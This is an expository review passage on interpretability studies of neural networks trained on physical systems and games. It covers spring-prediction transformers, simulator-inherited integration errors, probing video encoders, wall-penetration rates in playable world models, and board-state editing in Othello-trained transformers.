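Kantamneni and colleagues developed their tests on a task where the method seems obvious. Each sequence contained pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w for each sequence, and the network had to predict the next y. The intermediate is w. They proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the activations.
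2. Networks that represent the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some layer's activations. To measure this, they ran the probe backwards and predicted the activations from the intermediate.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The larger networks usually encoded w, but many of the smaller ones did not. For the fourth criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues used the backwards probe to write w = 0.5 into the activations for every sequence, then checked whether the network multiplied by 0.5. The intervention fully succeeded in 4 of the 25 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16.

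The failures are hard to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a network can solve the task without computing w = y₁/x₁, because it can calculate y₂ as (x₂/x₁)y₁ instead of (y₁/x₁)x₂. Alternatively, the 16 networks may have used w in a form that the backwards probe reproduced too crudely. Nobody knew independently which networks used w, so the practice task couldn't show how often the intervention misses a method that a network uses.

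### Results for the spring

The table gives results for undamped springs, then for moderately damped ones. The reading and explaining scores are R² values (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) from the best network. The last row gives the share of the 25 networks that passed an intervention test.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
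| Probe reads the intermediate | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Intermediate explains the activations | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Intervention succeeds | 0.44 / no result | 0.44 / no result | 0.72 / no result |

Without damping, the matrix exponential scored highest on every criterion, but the other two methods also scored well. They would be expected to do so even if no network used them, because all three intermediates depend on ω and Δt. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and tested them for the other two methods. The scores for reading and explaining were close to those from real networks, so the evidence for the multistep and Taylor methods may be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

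The criteria do not include a comparison with an untrained network, so the case for the matrix exponential depends mostly on the interventions. In the test behind the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction made from one intermediate. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than a constant guess, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. This is a weak test, but the matrix exponential's errors were also about ten times smaller.

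In a more demanding test, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the time step inside the network. They calculated the value each intermediate would have for a different Δt, wrote that value into the activations, and checked whether the network now predicted the motion for that step. They did this in two networks, one of which they chose because its activations best fitted the multistep and Taylor methods. The matrix exponential gave the most accurate predictions in both networks.

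### Why the networks did not use a cheap rule

The time steps in the undamped experiment ranged from zero to a full period of the spring. A mass that starts at (1, 0) is back there after a full period, but Euler's rule puts it at (1, −6.28). A Taylor expansion needs about twenty terms to come within 0.01 of the right answer at that step length. Only about 8% of the sequences had ωΔt below 0.5, where a few terms are enough. Kantamneni and colleagues give this as the reason the exact method makes sense for the task. Accurate predictions at long steps would rule out Euler's rule without looking inside the network.

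A shortcut also wouldn't have saved the network any computation. For a single spring, Euler's rule and the matrix exponential both multiply the state by a 2 × 2 matrix, so a network that has the exact matrix can apply it with the same amount of computation. The best-fitting hypothesis did come from the list of human methods, but it was the exact method rather than one of the shortcuts.

It is less clear whether the networks could easily have learned a multistep rule. *Transformers for Modeling Physical Systems* (Geneva and Zabaras, 2020) offers a proof that one attention layer can approximate the whole Adams family of multistep rules. The proof makes the attention weights proportional to the rule's coefficients. But attention weights are always positive, and every Adams rule of this kind beyond Euler's has at least one negative coefficient, such as the −1/2 in the two-step rule, so the proof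 as written covers only Euler's rule.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) found that this limit matters in practice. They trained a transformer consisting only of a single attention unit to predict a spring's next position from the last two. It succeeded on a stiff spring, for which both coefficients are negative, but failed on a softer one, for which they are about 1.24 and −0.98. Adding a second attention unit fixed the problem, because the network could then subtract one unit's output from the other's. Kantamneni's networks had one unit per layer but up to five layers, and the extra layers may also be enough to overcome the limit.

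### Where the matrix might come from

Calling the result "the matrix exponential method" may be an overstatement. An engineer who uses this method knows ω and Δt and calculates e^(AΔt) from them. The network receives only a list of states, without ω or Δt, and it could find the same matrix by fitting one that maps each state to the next.

In the example with a step of 2, the first three states are (1, 0), (−0.42, −0.91) and (−0.65, 0.76). The unknown matrix W must turn the first state into the second, so its first column is (−0.42, −0.91). It must also turn the second into the third, so its second column is (0.91, −0.42). Ordinary regression therefore recovers the entries of e^(AΔt) without calculating an exponential or a sine, or using any knowledge of springs.

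Transformers can learn to infer a linear update rule from the sequence they are given. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024), Sander, Giryes and colleagues trained simplified transformers on sequences where a hidden matrix W turns each state into the next, with a new W for every sequence. The trained networks first estimated W from the sequence and then applied it. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) describes how a deeper transformer could in principle estimate such a matrix by regression, with each layer slightly improving the estimate.

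Kantamneni and colleagues' tests can't separate the two accounts, because both predict that the network represents e^(AΔt) and that changing it changes the output. They were surprised that a transformer trained on springs that oscillate as they slow down also predicted springs too heavily damped to oscillate, but this result can't separate the accounts either. The textbook formulas for the two cases look quite different, and they took the result as a sign that the network uses a numerical method common to both. But regression would carry over just as well, since in both cases a single matrix turns each state into the next.

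### What a missing method would look like

The results were much weaker for damped springs. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations, and the multistep method did almost as well as the matrix exponential on the probe. This experiment was also the fairer test of whether the network would learn a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues limited the time step to a thirteenth of the undamped period to keep the motion from dying out too soon, and at that length even a third-order Taylor expansion is accurate to about 0.002 on an undamped spring. If networks tend to adopt approximations that take less computation when these are accurate enough, one should have appeared here.

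Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the network may have used a method that wasn't on their list. They also mention two less interesting explanations for the low scores. One is that a damped spring always ends up near zero, so a cruder method is enough for late predictions. The other is that the matrices contain more varying entries for the network to represent. Regression doesn't obviously explain the scores, because it would need e^(AΔt) with or without damping.

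Low scores for every candidate are what one would expect from a missing method that has nothing in common with the listed ones. A missing method can also hide behind a listed one. For example, an undamped spring obeys the exact rule

sₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) sₙ − sₙ₋₁,

which Duthé and colleagues use in a form that covers damping. It resembles a multistep method, but its coefficient depends on the spring. A network using this rule would need only the number cos ωΔt, which is also two of the four entries of e^(AΔt). A probe for the matrix would then score fairly well. Changing Δt inside the network would change cos ωΔt too, and the prediction would move in roughly the expected way.

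An intervention could distinguish the two rules by raising ω and lowering Δt so that their product stays the same. This would change the predicted next state under the matrix exponential, because (sin ωΔt)/ω and ω sin ωΔt both change, but not under the two-step rule. But a researcher would only think of this experiment after considering the two-step rule as a candidate.

Later work on planets shows how misleading an incomplete list can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999, yet the law of gravitation they recovered from it changed with the part of the data they looked at. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training set-up and varied how many past positions the network could use. With two positions, probes read the gravitational force with an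 R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.9. With a hundred positions, they read the ellipse better than the force, at about 0.998 and 0.9.

Someone who probed the second network for force alone would have got a score of 0.9, higher than any probe score in the spring study, and might well have concluded that the network calculates forces. Liu and colleagues used probes but did not intervene on the networks, so we don't know whether either network uses the information the probes found. Still, for the same kind of network trained on the same orbits, the human description that fit best depended on how much of the past the network was given.

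### Inherited integration errors

Kantamneni and colleagues generated their sequences from the exact solution, so the data contained no approximation for the networks to copy. Training data for physical prediction often come from a simulator, in which case the network also learns the simulator's errors.

Suppose a simulator applies Euler's rule to the spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.1. Each step adds 1% to the energy, and the swings grow by about 37% over one cycle. A network that learns perfectly from this data will find the matrix I + AΔt and predict the same growing swings. Because the simulator used Euler's rule to generate the data, the network would be imitating the rule rather than discovering it.

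Physics engines usually move an object at its newly updated velocity, which keeps the swings from growing but makes the spring oscillate slightly too fast. With a step of 1, a cycle takes exactly 6 steps instead of about 6.28. If a network also predicted a 6-step cycle, its training data would be the first place to look for the cause.

In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) found that a network had inherited a related kind of error, which comes from dividing space rather than time into steps. They simulated a simple fluid and trained the network to supply one term of its equation, while a conventional formula calculated another. The predictions were fairly good when that formula was as crude as the simulator's own. A nominally far more accurate formula made them worse, with false ripples even on the example used for training. Mohan and colleagues conclude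 that the network had learned the simulator's errors along with the physics, and that its success depended partly on the formula's errors happening to match the simulator's.

A network doesn't always inherit such errors. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) trained networks only on the output of crude solvers, then compared the networks and the solvers with a more accurate reference. In some conditions the networks were closer to the reference than the solvers were. One network was trained only on the early, smooth part of a fluid simulation, where its solver made small errors, and later moved shock waves more accurately than the solver. Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to the networks' design, which favoured simpler and more regular behaviour than the solver's, and they do not expect networks to outperform their solvers in general.

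Training can also introduce an integration error even when the data are perfect. In many designs, the network outputs only the rate of change, and a conventional integrator uses it to compute predictions. Training fits these predictions to the data, so the network learns an error that cancels the integrator's. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) derives the altered equation that a network learns under several such designs.

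Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, work out the effect for motions of the form e^(λt), where the real part of λ is the rate of growth and the imaginary part is the frequency. With Euler's rule and a step of length h, the network learns

λ̂ = (e^(λh) − 1)/h

instead of λ. For the undamped spring with ω = 1, λ is the imaginary unit i, and a step of 0.1 gives λ̂ ≈ −0.05 + 0.998i. The learned spring therefore has friction that the real one lacks, and it loses about 27% of its swing in each cycle. During training nobody would notice, because Euler's rule adds the lost energy back. The friction appears only when someone runs the learned equation with a better integrator.

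The error can also go the other way. Lu and Tsai trained a network on a damped pendulum with a popular fourth-order integrator. Its predictions fitted the data points, but it learned a pendulum whose swings grow. They show that smaller steps or higher-order rules of the same type do not generally fix this. They recommend the implicit midpoint rule, which uses the rate of change halfway between the old state and the new one. With this rule, the learned version of the undamped spring keeps a constant swing, and at a step of 0.1 its frequency is off by less than 0.1%.

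## Motion, contact and hidden objects in video models

The transformers trained on a spring were tiny, and each tracked a single object. A network trained on ordinary video has to learn what the objects are, how they move and what they can pass through. A physics engine stores all of this in explicit variables. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) listed five assumptions that physics engines make, turned each into a prediction about a network's activations, and tested the predictions on two families of large video networks.

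Both families, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, are encoders. They convert a clip into activations that other programs can use, but don't produce video. Both are trained on clips with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict the activations that the hidden parts would produce, and VideoMAE-v2 learns to fill in the missing pixels.

### Where physical information appears

Joseph and colleagues started with IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated clips in matched pairs, one possible and one impossible. The two clips differ at only one moment, when an object in the impossible clip might vanish, reverse its path or turn from a cube into a cone. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to tell the clips apart. Probes in the early layers of V-JEPA 2 scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose sharply to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, a transition Joseph and colleagues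 call the Physics Emergence Zone, and fell again towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably.

The probe fails on the early layers even though they receive the same clip, so information already present in the input can't fully explain its later success. The improvement also seems to be related to order in time, because probes that detect shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, while probes that count objects or classify photographs did not.

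### Five predictions from the physics engine

The first prediction was that a network would compute velocity before acceleration, because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes. To test it, Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball on a frictionless floor, in 392 videos with constant velocity and 280 with constant acceleration. Probes could read acceleration as early as velocity, so there was no sign of two stages. But every ball in the acceleration videos started from rest. In the two thirds of a second that a video lasts, a ball accelerating at 4 m/s² travels 0.9 metres and one accelerating at 8 m/s² travels 1.8 metres. A probe that reads only distance or average speed would therefore appear to read acceleration. The prediction also fits an observer better than a game engine, which starts from forces and calculates acceleration before velocity.

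The second prediction was that the network would represent motion as an engine does, with a horizontal and a vertical velocity. Probes instead found speed in the early layers and direction only at the Physics Emergence Zone, which suggests that the network handles the two separately. This may be because the amount of change between two frames indicates a ball's speed but not its direction. An engine would make the same predictions with either set of coordinates, so this result matters little.

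An engine computes an object's motion once and uses the result for every purpose. The third prediction was therefore that a network would use the same activations to represent direction of motion and to separate possible from impossible clips. The probes for each quantity pick out a subspace of the 1,024-dimensional activation space. Only 7–13% of the plausibility subspace lay within the direction subspace, about what would be expected by chance. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace captures k/1,024 of another subspace. In layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so the expected overlap was 13.3%, and the measured overlap was 12.9%.

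Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction to judge plausibility, but the geometry doesn't quite establish this. An engine could use a ball's velocity to predict its next position, compare the prediction with the next frame, and store the mismatch as a new variable. The mismatch would depend on the velocity but would not overlap with it.

The fourth prediction was that each motion variable would take up only a few dimensions. To count them, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction of motion took up about 40–50 features at the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output, although a game engine needs only two numbers for it.

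The researchers then tried to steer the activations towards a chosen direction of motion. Steering along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, but steering along all of them reduced it to less than 0.5 degrees. In a stricter test, they measured the result with a probe trained on separate videos, and steering along 20 probes reduced the error from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. Both tests used a probe to measure the outcome, so it's unclear whether steering would have changed the network's own predictions.

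Some of these dimensions may be copies. If an engine kept forty copies of a ball's velocity, changing one would leave the other thirty-nine intact, and the steering results would look much the same. Even if they are copies, there would be no single variable to find and edit.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a smaller VideoMAE network encodes plausibility in far fewer directions. Removing two or three directions reduced probes to near chance, and adding one vector at layer 5 made the probe there classify every clip as impossible. But that vector consists of the probe's own weights, so adding it necessarily raises the probe's score. Adding the same vector at later layers had no effect, which Alam takes as a sign that the physics is localised in the earlier layers. But a change at a later layer can't affect a probe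 at layer 5.

Lastly, Joseph and colleagues predicted that particular patches of the image would hold a ball's motion, because an engine keeps a separate record for each object. In the early layers the signal did depend on location, but no single patch held enough of it to reveal the ball's direction. From layer 8 onwards, individual patches all over the frame revealed the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

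By contrast, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three large video-generating networks and found that speed, direction and gravity were easiest to read at the object itself. Averaging the 1–2% of tokens (the units into which the network divides a clip) around the object worked better than averaging all of them. This is closer to an engine's record for each object, but the researchers used the simulator's coordinates to locate the object, so the result does not show that the network keeps such records itself.

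### Suppressing attention to nearby patches

The network divides each clip into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and eight time steps of two frames each. Some attention heads, the units that combine information from different patches, draw mainly on patches nearby in space and time. These heads appear at the Physics Emergence Zone. To find out whether they matter, Joseph and colleagues set the attention between nearby patches in that zone to zero and rescaled the rest.

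| Attention removed | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Some of these changes sharply reduced performance on both physical tasks but hardly affected photo classification. Joseph and colleagues infer that direction and plausibility depend on the same local processing, even though they occupy different subspaces.

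The last two rows are also better evidence than the overlap measurement that plausibility doesn't simply follow from direction. The plausibility probe was close to chance when direction scored 0.83, but was still 61.7% accurate when direction was almost unreadable.

### What the encoder results refute

Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders do not represent physics in the compact, reusable variables of an engine. The evidence for this is fairly good for direction of motion. But all five predictions are about how a network stores a quantity, while engineering shortcuts are about what a calculation leaves out. A network could spread velocity over fifty dimensions and still treat slow objects as stationary or fill in the notches in an object's shape.

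The ball videos could not have revealed such shortcuts. In the constant-velocity set, the slowest ball moved at 1 m/s, so no ball was still long enough for an engine to stop simulating its motion. The balls were also spheres, so their simplified collision bodies matched their visible outlines, and they had nothing to hit. The encoder results are evidence against an engine-like model of the world, at least in these networks, but they do not test Ullman and colleagues' idea of shared approximations.

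Joseph and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied only encoders trained on partly hidden clips, and generators may work differently. They did not examine contact, forces or long sequences of events, and results from a toy ball may not apply well to natural video.

Joseph and colleagues also cite contrasting evidence from a transformer trained on numerical simulations of physical equations rather than video. Changing only a few dimensions was enough to steer it, and each dimension corresponded to a recognisable physical phenomenon. They infer that whether a network has compact variables depends on its training data and objective.

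Training on simulated physics doesn't guarantee such variables, though. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested whether an encoder trained on simulated fluids organises its activations around fluid quantities. The encoder failed all three criteria, which were fixed in advance. It beat an untrained network on three quantities, but was matched or outperformed by two control networks, one trained only on still frames and the other on fluid-like patterns that changed according to made-up rules.

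### Contact in playable worlds

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, and some generate video that responds to a player's controls. Developers hope that these will replace hand-built engines. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 papers and assessed the field against eight capabilities of a conventional simulator. They judge that world models can already replace simulators for interaction and control in some settings, but that no learned model can guarantee that its worlds obey physical laws.

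For solid objects, engines enforce two rules. First, the gap between two objects must never fall below zero, and a careful engine checks this along the whole path of a movement. Second, when a movement would break the first rule, the engine replaces it with the closest one that is allowed. If u is the intended movement and n is a vector of length 1 pointing straight out of the wall, the replacement is

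v = u − min(0, u·n) n.

Suppose a wall lies to the east, so its normal is n = (−1, 0), and the player tries to move by u = (0.6, 0.8). Then u·n = −0.6, and the corrected movement is v = u − (u·n)n = (0, 0.8). The engine removes the part of the movement that leads into the wall and keeps the rest, so the player slides along the wall.

*Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six playable world models keep the player from passing through solid objects. The study used 100 routes through scenes built in Unreal Engine, 66 leading into a wall and 34 into some other object. Each test began with real footage from the engine. Between half a second and three seconds before contact, the world model began generating the frames, while the player's command to keep moving continued for five seconds. A separate program then reconstructed the camera's path from the generated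 frames and placed it on the engine's map. This method correctly judged 366 of 391 test videos with known outcomes.

A video counted as a violation if the camera entered an obstacle or skipped through it, or if the obstacle disappeared as the camera approached. Dai and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first was a written instruction that gave the obstacle and its distance and told the model to stop or slide. The second was a separate depth-estimation network that stopped the camera before a collision. The third was a small added network, called a head, that read the world model's activations and replaced dangerous movements with safe ones. The table shows how many of the 100 routes ended in a violation.

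| World model | No remedy | Written instruction | Depth network | Added head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89 | 94 | 2 | 7 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 86 | 83 | 0 | 15 |
| Echo-WM | 86 | 86 | 2 | 3 |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77 | 80 | 4 | 30 |
| WorldPlay2 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hy-Nomas | 95 | 95 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 74 | 75 | 10 | 16 |

WorldPlay2 did much better than the others partly because it tends to back away from the obstacle, against the player's command. The problem also occurs outside game-engine scenes. When the models started from a single still image from another source, violation rates ranged from 16% to 67% with fixed obstacles and from 11% to 47% with moving ones, according to two AI judges.

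Walking through a wall in a video model must have a different cause from tunnelling in a game engine, although the two errors look alike. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the camera in LingBot-World 2.0 moves only 7.5 centimetres between frames, so an engine that checked for overlap at every frame would easily detect a collision with a pillar. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training videos rarely, if ever, show a wall blocking a command, so the models have had little chance to learn what should happen. An auditor could separate the two causes by varying the camera's speed and the wall's thickness. Tunnelling becomes rarer as the movement slows or the wall thickens, but errors caused by a gap in the training data need not follow this pattern.

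### Objects out of view

An engine's record of an object doesn't depend on the camera. When a player turns away from a rolling barrel, the engine stops drawing it but keeps updating its position, so the barrel is further along when the player turns back. Some games delete distant objects to save memory, but a programmer has to write that rule.

The video models that Dai and colleagues tested generate each stretch of video from earlier frames and the player's commands, and store no explicit geometry. Once the frames that showed an object have dropped out of the model's memory, the model has to invent what appears when the camera points there. This likely leads to errors that Wang and colleagues describe as common in generative models: objects appear or disappear without cause, the shape of a scene drifts over long sequences, and the same action has different visible results at different times.

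How often this happens is less clear than how often contact fails. Dai and colleagues count an obstacle as vanished only if it disappears while the camera is moving towards it. IntPhys does cover hidden objects, with clips in which something disappears behind a screen and reappears elsewhere. The probe's accuracy on these clips also rises a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, but this shows only that the activations differ between two finished clips, not that a generator would keep track of a hidden object in its own videos.

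A direct test would be to have a video model show a rolling ball, turn the camera away for a few seconds and turn it back. If the ball has moved the right distance, the model has in effect continued the simulation. If the ball is where it was when the camera turned away, the model has frozen it, as a game engine freezes a sleeping object. If the ball is missing or has changed colour, that would suggest the model kept no record of it.

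Tests like this have to work from the pictures. Of the 163 papers in the survey that present a working system, only 6 describe one that lets a user look up an object's state or a physical parameter while the system runs, which takes one line of code in a conventional engine.

### What the video shows and what the activations contain

Dai and colleagues added a head with fewer than two million weights and trained it on 729 Unreal Engine videos labelled with true distances. Before LingBot-World 2.0 had generated the frames, the head could predict from the model's activations whether a movement would hit something. The same kind of head did little or no better than leaving the command unchanged when it worked from the pixels or from the latent, the compressed form in which the generator handles video. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model already has information about contact but fails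 to use it.

This goes a little beyond the evidence. The depth network in their comparison used only the decoded frames and still prevented nearly all violations on five of the six models, so the pixels do contain the information. The activations make it easier for a small network to extract. The activations may also contain only the distances to nearby surfaces, which a model needs to draw a scene in perspective, and the head may have learned to do the collision check itself. Either way, the unmodified models don't use the information to stop at walls. The head prevents violations by changing the player's command, not how the model responds to it.

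Researchers also dispute whether generators can distinguish plausible events from implausible ones. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video by removing the noise step by step. To get the activations for an existing video, they ran this process backwards, from the clip to noise. Probes then separated possible clips from impossible ones with 81.27% accuracy in Wan, a generator with 1.3 billion weights, compared with 71.36% in a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the latent were 50% accurate. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself constructs the physical signal, even when its own videos break the same laws.

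Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, reproduced the result for the latent and found a weakness in it. The probe received an average over all frames, in which a ball present only in the first half of a clip looks the same as one present only in the second half. Ghorbani divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measured the absolute change in the latent in each cell from one frame to the next. A linear probe on these changes identified the impossible clip in 77.9% of pairs. The signal was therefore already in the input, in a form that the earlier probes could not detect. The generator may still make it much easier to detect, since Ghorbani's best probe classified only 62.1% of single clips correctly.

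In the same paper, Ghorbani looked for hidden physical knowledge in networks that generate human movement from a written description. At each step, such a network also produces an estimate of the finished movement. A fifth of the way through, a simple probe on the activations predicted the figure's final balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the balance calculated from the estimate. This apparent sign of hidden knowledge disappeared when Ghorbani trained equally flexible probes on both. The estimate then reached 0.89 and the activations 0.86, and combining them did not improve the prediction. The one clear exception was how fast a jumping figure would fall, where adding the activations to the estimate raised the R² from 0.35 to 0.43. This advantage had almost gone by 60% of the way through.

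These networks also sometimes generate figures that hover a few centimetres above the ground. This resembles the error in the catalogue where a sleeping crate stays in the air after its floor is removed. A prompt for a person walking on a balance beam nearly always produces hovering. The network generates the person but no beam, which explains the hovering without a sleep rule, at least in this case.

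None of these probing results shows that a generator uses a physical quantity. Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one block of layers at a time while Wan was generating a video, and measured the damage to plausibility. Blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, although probes worked best on block 22. How well a probe works on a block is therefore a poor guide to how much that block affects the outcome. However, they measured the damage with a probe, and they describe the causal evidence as partial.

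Kneifl and colleagues came closer by looking at the generated video itself. They trained a probe on the full set of activations, without averaging over tokens. When they pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, a ball in the generated video rolled the other way. This makes direction of motion the best-supported case of a physical quantity that a video generator uses. Steering with a single direction in the activations is consistent with Joseph and colleagues' result, because that direction has a separate component for every token and can change the whole clip at once. The experiment does not test for a shortcut, since a generator would need to represent which way a ball is rolling whether or not it used an engine's approximations.

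Most of these studies used simulators to make their tests, which is different from training the networks on a simulator's output. Joseph and colleagues' ball videos came from one physics simulator and Kneifl and colleagues' from another. Dai and colleagues used Unreal Engine to train the added heads and set up the routes. Ghorbani's movement networks learned from recordings of real people.

The origin of the training footage matters more for playable worlds, because recorded gameplay is a convenient source of video with known key presses. A world model trained on gameplay could copy the engine's errors, as networks trained on crude fluid simulations have done, but it could also copy correct behaviour. WorldPlay2, the only one of the six models that responds to key presses, reproduced 31% of the sliding along walls that Unreal Engine would have produced, while the other five reproduced at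 most 7%. The sliding is probably imitation of an engine's collision response if WorldPlay2 learned from recorded games, but it might be convergence if the model learned only from footage of the real world.

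## Editable game state in networks trained on Othello and moving discs

A programmer can move an object in a hand-built engine by changing a few stored numbers, and the next frame shows the object in its new place. It is hard to determine exactly what picture a large video model should produce after such a change, so the clearest tests use much smaller networks, trained on worlds simple enough that a program can compute the correct response to every edit.

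A hand-built simulator stores a state, such as the position and velocity of every object, applies a rule to compute the next state, and draws the result. Board games have a similar structure. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game as a starting board, a rule that lists the legal moves on any board, and a rule that gives the new board after a move. In both cases the past affects the future only through the state, so changing the state is enough to change what follows.

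### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 25 million weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the network had to predict the next one. Its input included neither the board nor the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Of the four possible opening moves, they then chose one and removed every game that began with it from the training set. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

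A nonlinear probe read the contents of each square from the activations with 1.7% error at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

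Linear probes had failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong categories. The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

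A high probe score alone would be weak evidence that the network tracks flips, because much of the board can be predicted without working out any. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a predictor that knew who had placed each disc and when, but not which discs had since changed colour. It was correct for about 80% of squares. Garg's linear probe for "black" and "white" scored only 74%, so its score is no evidence of tracking flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, which is hard to explain unless the network tracks them.

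Later studies found the board in other networks too. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) read it from a single-layer transformer, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found it in seven language models they trained on Othello. Neither the training data nor the design contained a board, so the networks converged on one of the quantities in the catalogue, the contents of each square.

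It is more doubtful whether the networks also learn the engineer's method. A game-playing engine keeps one board and changes it after every move. A transformer can't do this, because when a layer computes the board after move 19, only later layers can use the result at move 20. A game can last 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers to work out all their effects.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network instead combines many local rules. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This rule goes wrong if B4 or C4 already belonged to that player, and later layers have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that short rules accurately describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons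 in one part of layer 5, which leaves more than half unexplained. The same paper cites *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't fit the local-rule description.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. As a commenter on Lin's post pointed out, an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if all its checks ran at once. But the network's bookkeeping is inexact, unlike an engine's. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal choices may come from positions that the local rules handle badly, though they had not checked this.

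### Four rule sets and three ways to edit

It's not very surprising that these networks represent the board, because legal moves in Othello are hard to predict without tracking it. A more informative test is to vary how much of the state the task requires. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a transformer of the same size on several worlds and tried to edit the state of each one.

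Four of the worlds were versions of Othello. One had the standard rules. In another, players could place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs still flipped, though much less often (0.27 flips per move instead of 2.2). The other two were the same as these but without flipping.

For each test, Brodjian and colleagues took a game after 20 moves, changed the colour of one disc and calculated the new legal moves. They then tried to make the same change inside the network, in three ways:

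1. **Smallest change.** A linear probe reads the state s from the activations z as Wz + b. The edit adds the smallest correction that moves this reading towards the target s*, which is αW⁺(s* − Wz − b), where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W and α sets the strength. At α = 1 the probe reads exactly s*.
2. **Gradient steering.** The edit nudges the activations a hundred times, each time in the direction that brings a nonlinear probe's reading closer to the target. It does this at a chosen layer and repeats it at later ones.
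3. **Inverse map.** A small network learns to predict the activations from the simulator's state, the reverse of what a probe does. Its output for the target state then replaces the activations at one layer.

The first two depend on what a probe has found. The inverse map can succeed even if the probes have found nothing useful, since it replaces all the activations at that point.

To score an edit, Brodjian and colleagues looked only at the part of the output that should change. If d_old is the prediction's distance from the correct output for the original state, and d_new its distance from the correct output for the edited state, then

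Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

The index runs from −1, where the edit had no effect, to +1, where the output is exactly right. At +0.8, the prediction is nine times as close to the edited world as to the original. An edit counts as successful if it reaches at least +0.4 and reduces the error over the whole output by at least a quarter.

The table gives results for the four versions of Othello and two versions of a world of moving discs. The probe scores are for nonlinear probes, where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

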